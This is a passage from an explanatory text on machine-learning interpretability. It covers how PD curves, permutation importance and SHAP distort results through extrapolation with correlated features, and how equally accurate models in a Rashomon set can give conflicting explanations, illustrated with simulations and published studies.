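1. **PD.** Setting every greenhouse to bright gives predictions of 1 for the warm ones and 0 for the cool ones, on average 0.5. Setting every greenhouse to dim gives an average of −0.5. Light seems to add 1 cm of growth, although it does nothing. The PD curve for temperature also rises by 1 cm, which is half of the true effect.
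2. **Permutation importance.** Shuffling the light column leaves half of the greenhouses as they were, on average. The rest become warm and dim or cool and bright, where the forest predicts 0 and has a squared error of 1. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, so light has an importance of 0.5 instead of 0.
3. **SHAP.** For a warm, bright greenhouse, the average prediction is 0 when no feature is known, 0.5 when either one is known and 1 when both are. Each feature therefore gets a share of 0.5. Under the true function, temperature would get 1 and light 0.

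If the forest had predicted 1 for warm, dim greenhouses and −1 for cool, bright ones, light would have had no effect under any of the three methods. That change would not alter any prediction for a real case. Someone can therefore hide or invent an effect in a PD curve by changing a model's predictions only at combinations of inputs that do not occur.

With continuous features, the share of unrealistic cases depends on the correlation. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. Among real cases with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2$ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. To compute the PD curve at $x_1 = 2$, the software combines this value with every observed $x_2$, and about 83% of those are more than two standard deviations away from 1.8. Permutation similarly creates unrealistic cases. In the real data, the two features differ by more than 1.34, which is three standard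 deviations of their difference, in 0.3% of cases. After one feature is shuffled, they differ by that much in 34% of cases.

SHAP needs an average prediction for every set of known features. When none or all of the features are known, it uses only real cases. For every other set, it combines values from the explained case with values from other cases. With 13 features, it does this for 8,190 of the 8,192 sets.

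### A house with a SHAP value of 448

The consequences can be extreme in a model with good test accuracy. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features to a well-known dataset of Boston house values, which has 506 cases and 13 features. The regression explained about 92% of the variance on test data, more than a neural network (85%) or a random forest (80%).

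Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so after the shuffle the regression did much worse than predicting the average value for every house. When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled the feature in a way that kept its relationship with the other features, the error rose by only 0.72.

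The SHAP values were just as implausible. One house was worth $8,800 and the model predicted $6,000, but the SHAP value of its property tax rate was $448,000. The calculation had used predictions as low as −$1 million. A house's SHAP values must add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so other features need large negative values to offset the $448,000. The SHAP values for access to motorways went down to about −$400,000.

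The regression was so vulnerable because its interaction terms multiply features, and an unusual combination can make the product very large. The random forest's importance scores changed much less when Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling. A forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes even for unusual cases. The neural network fell between the two, with an importance score for motorway access about four times as high under free shuffling as under restricted shuffling.

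### The test by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou

On real data, nobody knows what the importance scores should be, so in 2021 Hooker, Mentch and Zhou used a simulation to study how extrapolation affects permutation importance. The outcome is the sum of ten features, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The coefficients range from 0 to 1.5 and are listed in the table below. Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated, and all other features are independent. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou found that $X_1$ and $X_2$ tended to rank higher in machine learning models as the correlation rose, even though the coefficients stayed the same.

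Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with 2,000 cases each. The scores for the true function provide a baseline for judging the results. Shuffling a feature with coefficient $b$ raises the true function's squared error by $2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j) = b^2/6$, whatever the correlation. But if the new values of $X_j$ come from its distribution given the other features, only the variation in $X_j$ that the other features cannot predict contributes to the increase. The next table compares the two increases at a correlation of 0.9.

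| Feature | Coefficient | Free shuffling | New values that fit the other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| $X_3$, $X_4$, $X_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| $X_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| $X_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| $X_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

(For $X_3$ to $X_{10}$, the two columns should be equal. The small differences are sampling error in the last column.)

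With free shuffling, the linear regression and the neural network gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores close to those for independent features, which is correct for the first target. The random forest's scores for these two features rose. The rerun confirmed the inflation for forests but showed that a neural network can avoid it. The forest was the least accurate model, explaining 85% of the variance on new data against 99% for the others.

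The forest's scores probably rose because a split on $X_1$ also separates cases with a high $X_2$ from those with a low $X_2$, so it reduces the error by nearly the effect of both features. The trees therefore split on these two features earlier and more often, and have fewer splits left for the other features.

Borgonovo and colleagues treat the last column as the ground truth, so by their standard the linear regression was also wrong. That judgement counts a difference in definition as an error. The regression had learned the process almost perfectly, even for combinations that never occurred, and its scores correctly described the effect of free shuffling. By the second target, $X_1$ is less important than $X_7$, although the coefficient of $X_1$ is twice as large, because $X_2$ already contains most of the same information as $X_1$.

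### Two forests with the same fit

Grömping's simulation with two interacting features that have a correlation of −0.9 shows that test accuracy does not indicate how well a model extrapolates. Besides the two linear regressions discussed earlier, Grömping fitted two random forests of 1,000 trees, one in which each split could use only a single randomly chosen feature and one in which each split could use either feature. She compared all four models with the true function on a grid covering the full range of both features, including the corners where there are no data.

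| Model | Variance explained | Mean squared error on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with interaction | 96.2% | 0.04 |
| Linear regression without interaction | 94.4% | 29.3 |
| Forest, one random feature per split | 95.3% | 336.4 |
| Forest, both features at each split | 95.3% | 133.4 |

The two forests explain the same share of the variance, but one has two and a half times the squared error of the other on the grid. The regression without the interaction has the lowest accuracy of the four models, but its predictions away from the data are far better than either forest's. Correlation between the features accounts for only part of the forests' error. With uncorrelated features, their errors on the grid were still 84.1 and 31.9, because few cases lie in the corners even then.

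The effect curves of the first forest reflect these errors. The true PD curve for $x_2$ rises by 0.5 per unit, but the forest's PD curve is almost flat, with a slight rise in the middle and declines at both ends. This is because each ICE curve rises around the case's actual value of $x_2$ and falls elsewhere. At any given $x_2$, only a minority of the curves are rising, so averaging them hides the rise.

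The falling parts probably come from trees that split only on $x_2$. These trees learn the marginal curve, which falls because cases with a high $x_2$ have a low $x_1$. Splits on $x_1$ correct for this near the real cases, but nothing corrects for it at combinations without data.

The forest's ALE curve uses only local changes around real cases. It rose with roughly the correct slope in the middle of the range but declined slightly towards the ends, probably because there were too few cases there.

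Similar differences appear in real data. Grömping modelled the fuel economy of 392 cars with a random forest, which explained 87.9% of the variance, and a linear regression with several interactions, which explained 87.6%. The forest's PD and ALE curves for horsepower were similar to the regression's ALE curve, but the regression's PD curve differed. The data contain almost no cars with high horsepower and a small engine. The forest's predictions for such cars are flat, whereas the regression extrapolates its interaction terms to them.

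### Linear regression, forest and SVM compared

*PDP and Correlated Features*, Kronseder's chapter in a seminar book from LMU Munich, compares three learners on the same simulated processes. The first process is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ plus noise, with 500 cases and normally distributed features. Kronseder drew PD curves with independent features, with a correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and with $X_2$ as an exact copy of $X_1$, repeating each simulation 20 times.

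| | Independent features | Correlation of 0.9 | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Correct | Correct | $X_1$ gets the joint effect, the curve for $X_2$ fails |
| Random forest | Too flat at the ends | Not much worse | More variable, joint effect not recovered |
| SVM | Good, except at the ends | Right shape, but too flat | Flatter still |

The linear regression did well because the process is linear, so extending its linear fit beyond the data happens to give the right predictions. The SVM's curves may be flat because its predictions move back towards the constant where there are few training cases nearby, such as when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, and PD averages over many such combinations.

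When Kronseder replaced $X_1$ by $\sin(3X_1)$ in the data-generating process, the correlation impaired the forest and the SVM more. Their curves for both correlated features were distorted towards the joint effect of the two, so the linear feature seemed to have a curved effect. This error is harder to detect than a curve that is merely too flat, because the curved shape looks like a real effect.

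The ranking of the learners changed again with categorical features. In one simulation, a numerical feature was close to 1 in one category and close to 20 in the other. The PD curves of the linear regression and the SVM hardly changed from those with independent features, while those of the forest changed considerably. So no learner's PD curves are generally safe under dependence.

Kronseder also removed all cases in which both features lay between 0 and 1.5. Each feature still took values in that range in other cases, so plotting one feature at a time would not reveal the gap. When the features were independent, the curves of the forest and the SVM became less accurate, mainly for the feature with a nonlinear effect. When the features were correlated, both models' curves were far from the truth.

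Using real data on bicycle rentals in Washington, Kronseder examined two nearly identical features, the temperature and the feels-like temperature. Models with only one of the two showed a clear temperature effect. In a model with both, the two PD curves were flatter, and neither seemed to reflect the effect of temperature on rentals. The curves are flatter partly because the model divides one effect between two features, which would happen even if it extrapolated perfectly.

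### Keeping effect curves near the data

The simplest precaution is to draw the curve only where there are enough cases, for example between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature, and to mark the observed values along the axis. Analysts can also place the grid points at quantiles, so each step covers the same number of cases. A skewed feature such as income then has many grid points among ordinary incomes and few among the highest. This loses some detail in the tails, which may be what the reader cares about. None of these steps prevents unrealistic combinations of features, because a grid point in the middle of the range can still be paired with values of the other features that don't occur with it.

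Grömping recommends plotting the ICE curves with a point for each case's real prediction, which makes unrealistic combinations visible. If the curves behave differently near the points than far away from them, extrapolation is affecting the average. Averaging only the parts of the curves near the points would add the effects of correlated features. The average at each value would then include only cases that really have about that value, which turns the PD curve into the marginal curve.

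Grömping's own proposal is the stratified PD plot. The analyst divides the cases into groups by a correlated feature, such as quarters of $x_1$, and draws a separate PD curve for each group, limited to the values of $x_2$ that occur in it. The overall PD curve for the first forest was nearly flat, but the stratified plot recovered a rising curve in every group except the lowest quarter of $x_1$, where the curve still fell slightly. For the cars, the plot showed that fuel economy falls steeply with engine size when horsepower is low and hardly at all when it is high.

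Stratified curves are shorter and use fewer cases, and stratifying by many features at once becomes impractical. In the greenhouse data, each temperature group has only one level of light, so there is no curve to draw. This is the correct result, because the data contain no information about the effect of light on its own.

ALE needs no groups, and its small steps avoid most extrapolation. In *Comparison of ALE and PDP*, another chapter of the same seminar book, Bodensteiner demonstrates this with a handwritten prediction function that equals $x_1x_2x_3$, except that it jumps to $x_3^3$ when $x_3$ is at least 6 and $x_2$ is at most 4. That combination practically never occurs in the data, because $x_3$ stays close to $x_2$. PD still gave huge average predictions for low values of $x_2$, since $6^3$ is 216, while $x_1x_2x_3$ is at most 12 at $x_2 = 4$ and $x_3 = 6$. ALE showed no visible change.

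ALE's first drawback is that it needs more data. In a related example, Bodensteiner used 150 cases and the function $x_1x_2x_3$, with $x_1$ uniform between 0 and 0.5, $x_2$ averaging about 2 and $x_3$ scattered around $x_2$. The ALE curve for $x_1$ was so unsteady that its linear trend was barely recognisable, while the PD curve was a straight line. No model was fitted, so all the unsteadiness came from estimating the curve with so few cases. Wider intervals would have made the ALE curve smoother but coarser.

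The second drawback of ALE is that it includes part of the interaction between correlated features. In the same example, the slope of the function in $x_2$ is $x_1x_3$. PD averages this slope over all cases and gets 0.5, so its curve is a straight line. ALE averages the slope over cases with a given $x_2$, where $x_3$ is also about $x_2$, and gets $0.25x_2$, so its curve is the parabola $x_2^2/8$. Bodensteiner regards the parabola as the real relationship, because $x_2x_3$ is nearly $x_2^2$ in these data. Grömping rejects such curvature in a main effect, as described earlier, and is not confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

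An ALE curve does not necessarily show how real cases differ, even though it stays near the data. For the function $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, with $x_3$ again scattered around $x_2$, both ALE and PD show a slope of 1 for $x_2$, but cases with a higher $x_2$ do not have higher predictions on average because their $x_3$ is higher too. ALE also cannot help when two features always vary together, as with the duplicated features discussed earlier. In the greenhouse example, its curve for light rises by 1, just like the PD curve.

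### Importance scores without unrealistic cases

For importance scores, the alternative to free shuffling is conditional sampling, which replaces the values of a feature with others that fit the rest of the case. A simple version predicts the feature from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back. It can still produce impossible values. In an example by Borgonovo and colleagues with two uniform features and a correlation of 0.95, some of the new cases fell outside the range of the data. They therefore propose a version with two additional steps:

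1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, so that its median becomes 0 and its lowest and highest values become the tails.
2. Predict the converted feature from the other converted features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back.
4. Convert the result back to the original scale.

Step 4 can only return values within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that converting each feature separately to a normal distribution makes the features jointly normal. Many datasets violate this condition. In the greenhouse data, for example, each feature takes only two values, so it cannot be converted to a normal distribution.

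Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features built to match their joint distribution. For the Boston regression, knockoffs reduced the importance of the zoning feature only from 220 to 54, far above the 0.72 from the method with shuffled prediction errors. Conditional sampling requires a second model, for the features, and errors in that model can cause the original model to extrapolate again.

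Another solution is to remove the feature, refit the model and measure how much the error rises. Both models then make predictions only for real cases. This requires training a new model for every feature, which can take a lot of computation, and the rise in error describes the learning algorithm rather than one fitted model. The new model may rely more on the other features to make up for the missing one.

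Both approaches measure only what a feature adds to the others. For a linear process and unlimited data, removing feature $j$ from a linear regression raises the squared error by $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})$, and conditional sampling raises it by twice as much. If two features are exact copies, both methods give each one a score of zero, even if together they determine the outcome. An analyst can partly avoid this by shuffling or removing the copies as a group and reporting one score for both.

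Refitting can also help with effect curves. In the bicycle data, leaving out one of the two temperatures gave a clear curve for the other. Such a curve shows the joint effect of everything the remaining feature stands for. This is acceptable when both features measure the same temperature, but it would be misleading if they had different effects.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should query the model at unrealistic cases. Chen and colleagues call an explanation that does so, like interventional SHAP, "true to the model", and one that stays with realistic cases, like observational SHAP, "true to the data".

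The argument for querying a fitted model anywhere is that it has a definite output for every input. The greenhouse forest's prediction for a warm, dim greenhouse is a fact about the forest, and it is useful to the developer because it shows that the forest relies partly on light, which would cause errors if a customer built such a greenhouse. Likewise, the prediction of −1,000 for a Boston house is a good reason not to use that regression for unusual houses, and restricted shuffling would have hidden this problem.

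Freiesleben and König accept that such queries give further insight into a model and are useful for purposes such as debugging and robustness checks. But they argue that for most purposes people want to know how a model behaves where it is "at least putatively" qualified, and training qualifies it only where it had data. They compare querying a model where it had no data to asking a five-year-old who has never been to school about algebraic topology. The child may well answer, but the answer will not help. They consider it highly problematic that current explanation methods depend so much on extrapolation.

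This argument is strong if the goal is to learn about the process. The forest's prediction of 0 for a warm, dim greenhouse comes from averaging two trees, and no observation supports it. A plant scientist who read the PD curve as evidence that light promotes growth would be wrong, although the curve describes the forest correctly.

However, a model can be qualified even where it had no training data. Grömping's regression with the interaction term was almost exactly right in the empty corners because it had the same form as the process behind the data. If a physical law or an earlier experiment establishes that form, an analyst has good reason to extrapolate. Accuracy on the available data does not justify extrapolating, since the two forests had nearly the same accuracy there as the regression.

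Answering some questions requires unrealistic cases. Kronseder describes an imaginary model of potato size, in which potatoes grow larger with more soil and more water, but the plant dies if the two are out of proportion. All 100 farmers in the data keep the proportion right, so size appears to increase steadily with each feature, while the PD curves bend at about half of the maximum amount. The curve for water correctly describes what would happen on average if farmers changed only the water, because plants would die when the proportion was wrong. Kronseder, however, presents the bend as a failure of PD.

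The PD curve is correct in this example because Kronseder wrote the prediction function by hand. No learning algorithm could have discovered from the farmers' records that too much water kills the plants, because those farmers never overwatered. Finding out what water does on its own requires growing some potatoes with too much water.

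## Equally accurate models with different explanations

In most real datasets, related features vary separately at least a little, unlike soil and water in the potato example. The data then contain some information about each feature's own effect, but often too little to choose between competing models. Such models disagree on cases unlike those in the data, and their explanations can contradict each other even when their predictions for real cases are almost the same.

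### Two nearly identical features

Suppose that income, $Y$, depends on years of schooling, $x_1$, and that a dataset also records the age at which each person left school, $x_2$. Both features are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The process is $Y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, so school-leaving age has no effect of its own. Four models of income compare as follows.

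| Model | Expected squared error on new cases | Effect of schooling | Effect of leaving age |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 1.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1.020 | 0 | 1 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 1.080 | 3 | −2 |

The errors are so similar because $x_1 - x_2$ has a variance of only 0.02. On a test set of 200 cases, the model that uses only the irrelevant feature would have a lower error than the true function about one time in six by chance, and the model that uses both features equally would do so almost one time in three. PD and ALE describe all four models correctly, but depending on the model, a reader could conclude that leaving school later raises income, lowers it or makes no difference.

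Which of these models an analyst ends up with depends partly on the learning algorithm. As described earlier, a lasso tends to keep one of two correlated features, while a ridge regression gives both similar coefficients. A feature can also attract importance because it summarises several others, as de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, point out. Suppose the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and a third feature $X_3$ is also $X_1 + X_2$ plus a small error of its own. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise are independent with variance 1 and the small error has variance 0.04, the outcome has a correlation of 0.81 with $X_3$ but only 0.58 with $X_1$ or $X_2$. A boosted tree model will therefore split on $X_3$ first, although the other two features make it unnecessary. (In de Marchi and colleagues' own formula, $X_3$ also contains the noise of the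 outcome. That would make it useful for prediction, but the argument works without it.)

### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, an error measure $L$ and a margin $\eta$, it is

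$$R(\eta) = \Big\{ g \in \mathcal{F} : L(g) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} L(h) + \eta \Big\}.$$

The error can be the expected error on new cases or the average error on a validation set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives both versions and credits them to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. Other papers, including *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), measure the margin from the model with the lowest training error. The analyst chooses $\mathcal{F}$ and $\eta$, so a dataset has no single Rashomon set.

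For linear models with two features, the set is easy to work out. If both features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, a model whose slopes differ from the true ones by $d_1$ and $d_2$ has an additional expected squared error of

$$d_1^2 + 2\rho\, d_1 d_2 + d_2^2.$$

The slopes for which this is at most $\eta$ form an ellipse. When $\rho$ is high, the ellipse is long and thin, because raising one slope and lowering the other by the same amount reduces accuracy very little. The slope of $x_1$ can differ from its true value by up to $\sqrt{\eta/(1-\rho^2)}$. The next table applies this bound to the income example with $\eta = 0.02$, which is 1% of the variance of the outcome.

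| Correlation | Possible slopes of $x_1$ (true value 1) | Possible sums of both slopes (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 to 1.32 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 2 | 0.86 to 1.14 |

As the correlation between schooling and leaving age rises, the sum of their slopes varies slightly less among equally accurate models, but those models can divide the sum between the two features in almost any way. An analyst with these data could say with some confidence how much income rises when schooling and leaving age increase together, but not which of the two is responsible.

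*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to include simple models, so an analyst may be able to use a model that people can read directly without losing accuracy. But the simple model is only one member of the set, and its coefficients may describe the process behind the data no more accurately than those of the other models.

### Why noise and small samples enlarge the set

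With squared error, outcome noise raises every model's expected error by the same amount, so the Rashomon set (the models whose expected error is within a fixed margin of the best model's) stays the same. But noise also makes small differences in error harder to detect, so the analyst has to accept a wider margin.

Suppose a model differs from the true function by $D$ on a typical case (root mean square), and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. On a test set of $m$ cases, the model's mean squared error is higher than that of the true function by $D^2$ on average. The standard error of this difference is about $2\sigma D/\sqrt{m}$. The difference is therefore less than two standard errors if

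$$D^2 < \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Doubling the noise variance or halving the number of test cases doubles this limit. In the income example, the limit is 0.08 with 200 test cases, so even the model with slopes of 3 and −2 is a borderline case for the test to rule out. With 20,000 cases, the limit falls to 0.0008, and the slope of $x_1$ must be between 0.8 and 1.2.

As described earlier, Semenova and colleagues found that label noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models, such as shallower trees. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which builds on that work, a larger fraction of the models in such a simpler class performs nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues call this fraction the Rashomon ratio. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) mentions that adding noise also raises the ratio in ridge regression.

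A higher ratio does not always mean more varied explanations, because the ratio can also rise when the class of models gets smaller. Semenova and colleagues also define pattern diversity, the average difference between the distinct sets of labels that the good models predict, and give reasons why it tends to grow with label noise. Pattern diversity is more useful than the ratio to a reader of explanations, but it still measures predictions, and the four income models had very different effects with nearly identical predictions.

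### When the less true model predicts better

In the income example, the true function had the lowest expected error, if only by a small margin. It can lose even this advantage when analysts have to estimate the coefficients from a sample. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, demonstrates this with a regression on two features,

$$Y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where both features really affect the outcome. One analyst fits this correct form to $n$ cases, and another leaves out $x_2$. If the features have mean 0 and correlation $\rho$, the expected squared errors for new outcomes, averaged over the feature values in the sample, are

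$$\text{with } x_2: \quad \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{2}{n}\Big), \qquad \text{without } x_2: \quad \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big) + \beta_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2)(1 - \rho^2).$$

Each coefficient that an analyst has to estimate adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the error. Leaving out $x_2$ saves one of these terms but introduces a bias, which is the part of the contribution of $x_2$ that $x_1$ cannot take over. The model without $x_2$ predicts better when

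$$\sigma^2 > n\,\beta_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2)(1-\rho^2).$$

This is the two-feature case of a general condition that Shmueli cites. It has a simple interpretation. Solving it for $\beta_2$ gives

$$|\beta_2| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2)(1-\rho^2)}},$$

and the right-hand side is the standard error of the estimate of $\beta_2$. Omitting a real effect therefore improves prediction whenever the effect is smaller than its own standard error.

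The next table uses $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0.3$ and features with variance 1. Each row after the first changes one condition.

| Noise standard deviation | Cases | Correlation | Error with $x_2$ | Error without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.6 | 4.160 | **4.138** |
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 | **1.040** | 1.078 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.6 | **4.040** | 4.078 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | **4.160** | 4.170 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.9 | 4.160 | **4.097** |

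The lower error in each row is in bold. Omitting a feature lowers the error when noise is strong, the sample is small and the features are correlated. It also lowers the error when the omitted feature has a weak effect or varies little.

The better predictor in the first row gives a worse description of the process. Its effect curve for $x_2$ is flat, and its slope for $x_1$ averages 1.18 instead of 1 because it includes part of the effect of $x_2$. The correct form is not very informative here either, because its estimate of $\beta_2$ is right on average but has a standard error of 0.35. With normally distributed noise, the estimate would have the wrong sign in about one sample in five. An analyst who wants to know the effect of $x_2$ needs more data, whichever model has the lower test error.

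### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Models trained on the same data, with the same features and settings, can still have different explanations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tables of numerical data and 20 networks on a collection of news texts. Within each dataset, the networks were trained on the same cases in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Müller and colleagues kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

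These networks made nearly identical predictions. The average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities was between 0.002 and 0.03, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Müller and colleagues then explained the predictions with five methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and compared the explanations using measures such as the overlap between their most important features. For most combinations of method and measure, the explanations varied widely from one network to another. The main exception was that slope-based explanations on the simpler tables were numerically close to each other.

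SHAP and LIME use random sampling, so two of their explanations can differ even for the same network. Before comparing networks, Müller and colleagues measured this variation and found that the default numbers of samples in the software they used, 25 for SHAP and 50 for LIME, were too low for many of the networks, so they raised both to 300. The size of the remaining differences is harder to judge because, for SHAP and LIME, they divided the numerical distances by the largest one observed. The scaled distances indicate how varied the explanations were, but not whether the typical difference was large. The overlap between the top features does not have this problem, and it also varied considerably.

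A company that regularly retrains a model may have to give its customers different reasons for the same decisions, even if the new network has the same design and accuracy as the old one.

### How business researchers read SHAP and LIME

Despite these problems, researchers often treat the explanation of a single model as a finding about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. SHAP appeared in 94% of the studies. The strength of features was interpreted in 97.8% of them, and the direction in 75.4%.

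Wang and colleagues found that researchers in 42.5% of the studies had presented explanations of a model as facts about the data. For example, researchers might say that a feature makes customers leave when the explanation shows only that it raises the model's predicted risk of losing a customer. Claims that a feature was merely associated with the real outcome also counted. To be included in the 42.5%, a study also had to base practical recommendations on its explanations and contain no warning that the explanations applied only to the model. Human reviewers and a language model classified each study, and the human reviewers settled disagreements.

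The rate was much lower in leading journals, at 16.1% of 56 studies, which implies about 54% for the other 125, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of journals. Wang and colleagues also stopped their general search once they had 150 suitable studies out of more than a thousand results, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

### Testing the explanations on 81 simulated datasets

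To find out how often such readings would be correct, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome. The datasets covered every combination of four properties:

- 10, 20 or 30 features
- a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between two of the features
- 0, 5 or 10 squared terms
- 0, 5 or 10 interactions

For each dataset, they searched through several kinds of models, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and SVMs, and explained the one that performed best in validation.

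They scored the explanations in two ways. One is the direction score, which measures how often an explanation gives the right sign for a feature's effect. For SHAP, they moved one feature up or down by one to three standard deviations, kept the others fixed, and checked whether its SHAP value changed in the same direction as the true outcome. For LIME, they checked whether a feature's coefficient had the same sign as the effect of a small change in that feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give about 0.5. They averaged this score over the five features with the largest explanation values.

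The strength score is the rank correlation between two lists of feature importance, obtained by applying the same method to the fitted model and to the true process. It can range from −1 to 1.

Both methods scored well on average. SHAP recovered direction better than LIME, although LIME's average direction score was still at least 0.9 in all but the most demanding version of the test. But both methods did much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, LIME's direction scores fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. SHAP's strength scores also fell to about 0.5, which means that the two rankings still partly agreed but many features were in the wrong place.

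Part of the shortfall in SHAP's direction score comes from the test itself. For example, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2$, with independent standard normal features, changes at the rate $1 + x_2$ as $x_1$ rises. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$, which changes at the rate $1 + x_2/2$. The two rates have opposite signs when $x_2$ is between −2 and −1, which happens in 14% of cases. Even a perfect model would therefore score only 0.86 for this feature. The strength score is a fairer test because it applies the same method to the model and the process.

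### Accuracy and correlated features

Wang and colleagues next varied the accuracy of the models. For each dataset, they trained twelve boosted tree models, three in each of four accuracy ranges between 70% and 90%, by changing the settings and the amount of training data. More accurate models had better explanations on average. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy raised SHAP's direction score by 0.104.

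They conclude that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for an explanation to match the process. The claim that it is insufficient is well supported, since explanations of the best models sometimes failed. High accuracy is usually needed, but not always. In Grömping's example, a regression that was wrong almost everywhere had a PD curve with exactly the right slope.

Wang and colleagues compared explanations from ten of the best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. On average, a feature's rank varied by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Some features varied far more. In one dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh.

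Of the four properties of the data, correlation between features lowered the scores the most, even though only one pair of features in each dataset was correlated by design. Squared terms and interactions also lowered the scores, while the number of features made almost no difference. In a third of the datasets, the two features in the correlated pair were exact copies, so no amount of data could have shown how the process divided the effect between them. Real business data often contain many correlated features, which would probably make the problem worse. They also tend to be noisier than these simulated data, which had very little noise.

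### Agreement among good models as a warning sign

With real data, researchers cannot compute these scores because they do not know the process that produced the data. But they can check whether several good models give the same explanation. Wang and colleagues define explanation agreement as the rank correlation between two models' importance lists, averaged over all pairs of the ten models. For comparison, they measured prediction agreement, the share of cases for which two models predict the same outcome. The next table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with the scores across datasets.

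| Method | Kind of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Explanation agreement is a useful indicator of whether the ranking of features is right. For SHAP, it accounts for about 63% of the variation in the strength score (0.792 squared). It is a poor indicator of whether the directions are right, accounting for only about 11% of the variation. Prediction agreement has almost no relation to the strength score. This fits the income example, where models with nearly identical predictions ranked the features differently.

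The same check works for effect curves. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) pools the partial dependence curves of all good models and draws an interval around them to show how much they differ. In one example, on the energy efficiency of buildings, 90% of the best model's curve for surface area lay inside a fairly narrow interval. Disagreement can also guide data collection. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* points out that trees with similar errors can divide the cases differently, and that new observations are most useful where good models disagree.

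Accurate models can agree about an effect because they share an error. If a feature contains measurement noise, all accurate models will learn the same shrunken effect. Models of the same type may also share a bias. Linear regressions, for example, tend to miss curvature. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) therefore goes too far when it treats consistent PD curves across a Rashomon set as "strong evidence" that an effect belongs to the underlying phenomenon. Wang and colleagues are more careful. They treat disagreement as a warning without taking agreement as proof, and they recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

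The evidence is unclear on whether averaging the explanations of several good models helps. Wang and colleagues report in the main text of their paper that averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved the direction score, but in the appendix they report a significantly lower score. In both places, they report that averaging did not remove the worst failures. De Marchi and colleagues object to averaging on principle. They argue that there is only one true process, so an average of conflicting explanations is correct only if their errors cancel, and they know of no proof that the errors do. In the income example, averaging the slopes of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 0.5 for each feature, which is closer to the truth than the second model but further than the first.

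### Accurate orbits without the law of gravitation

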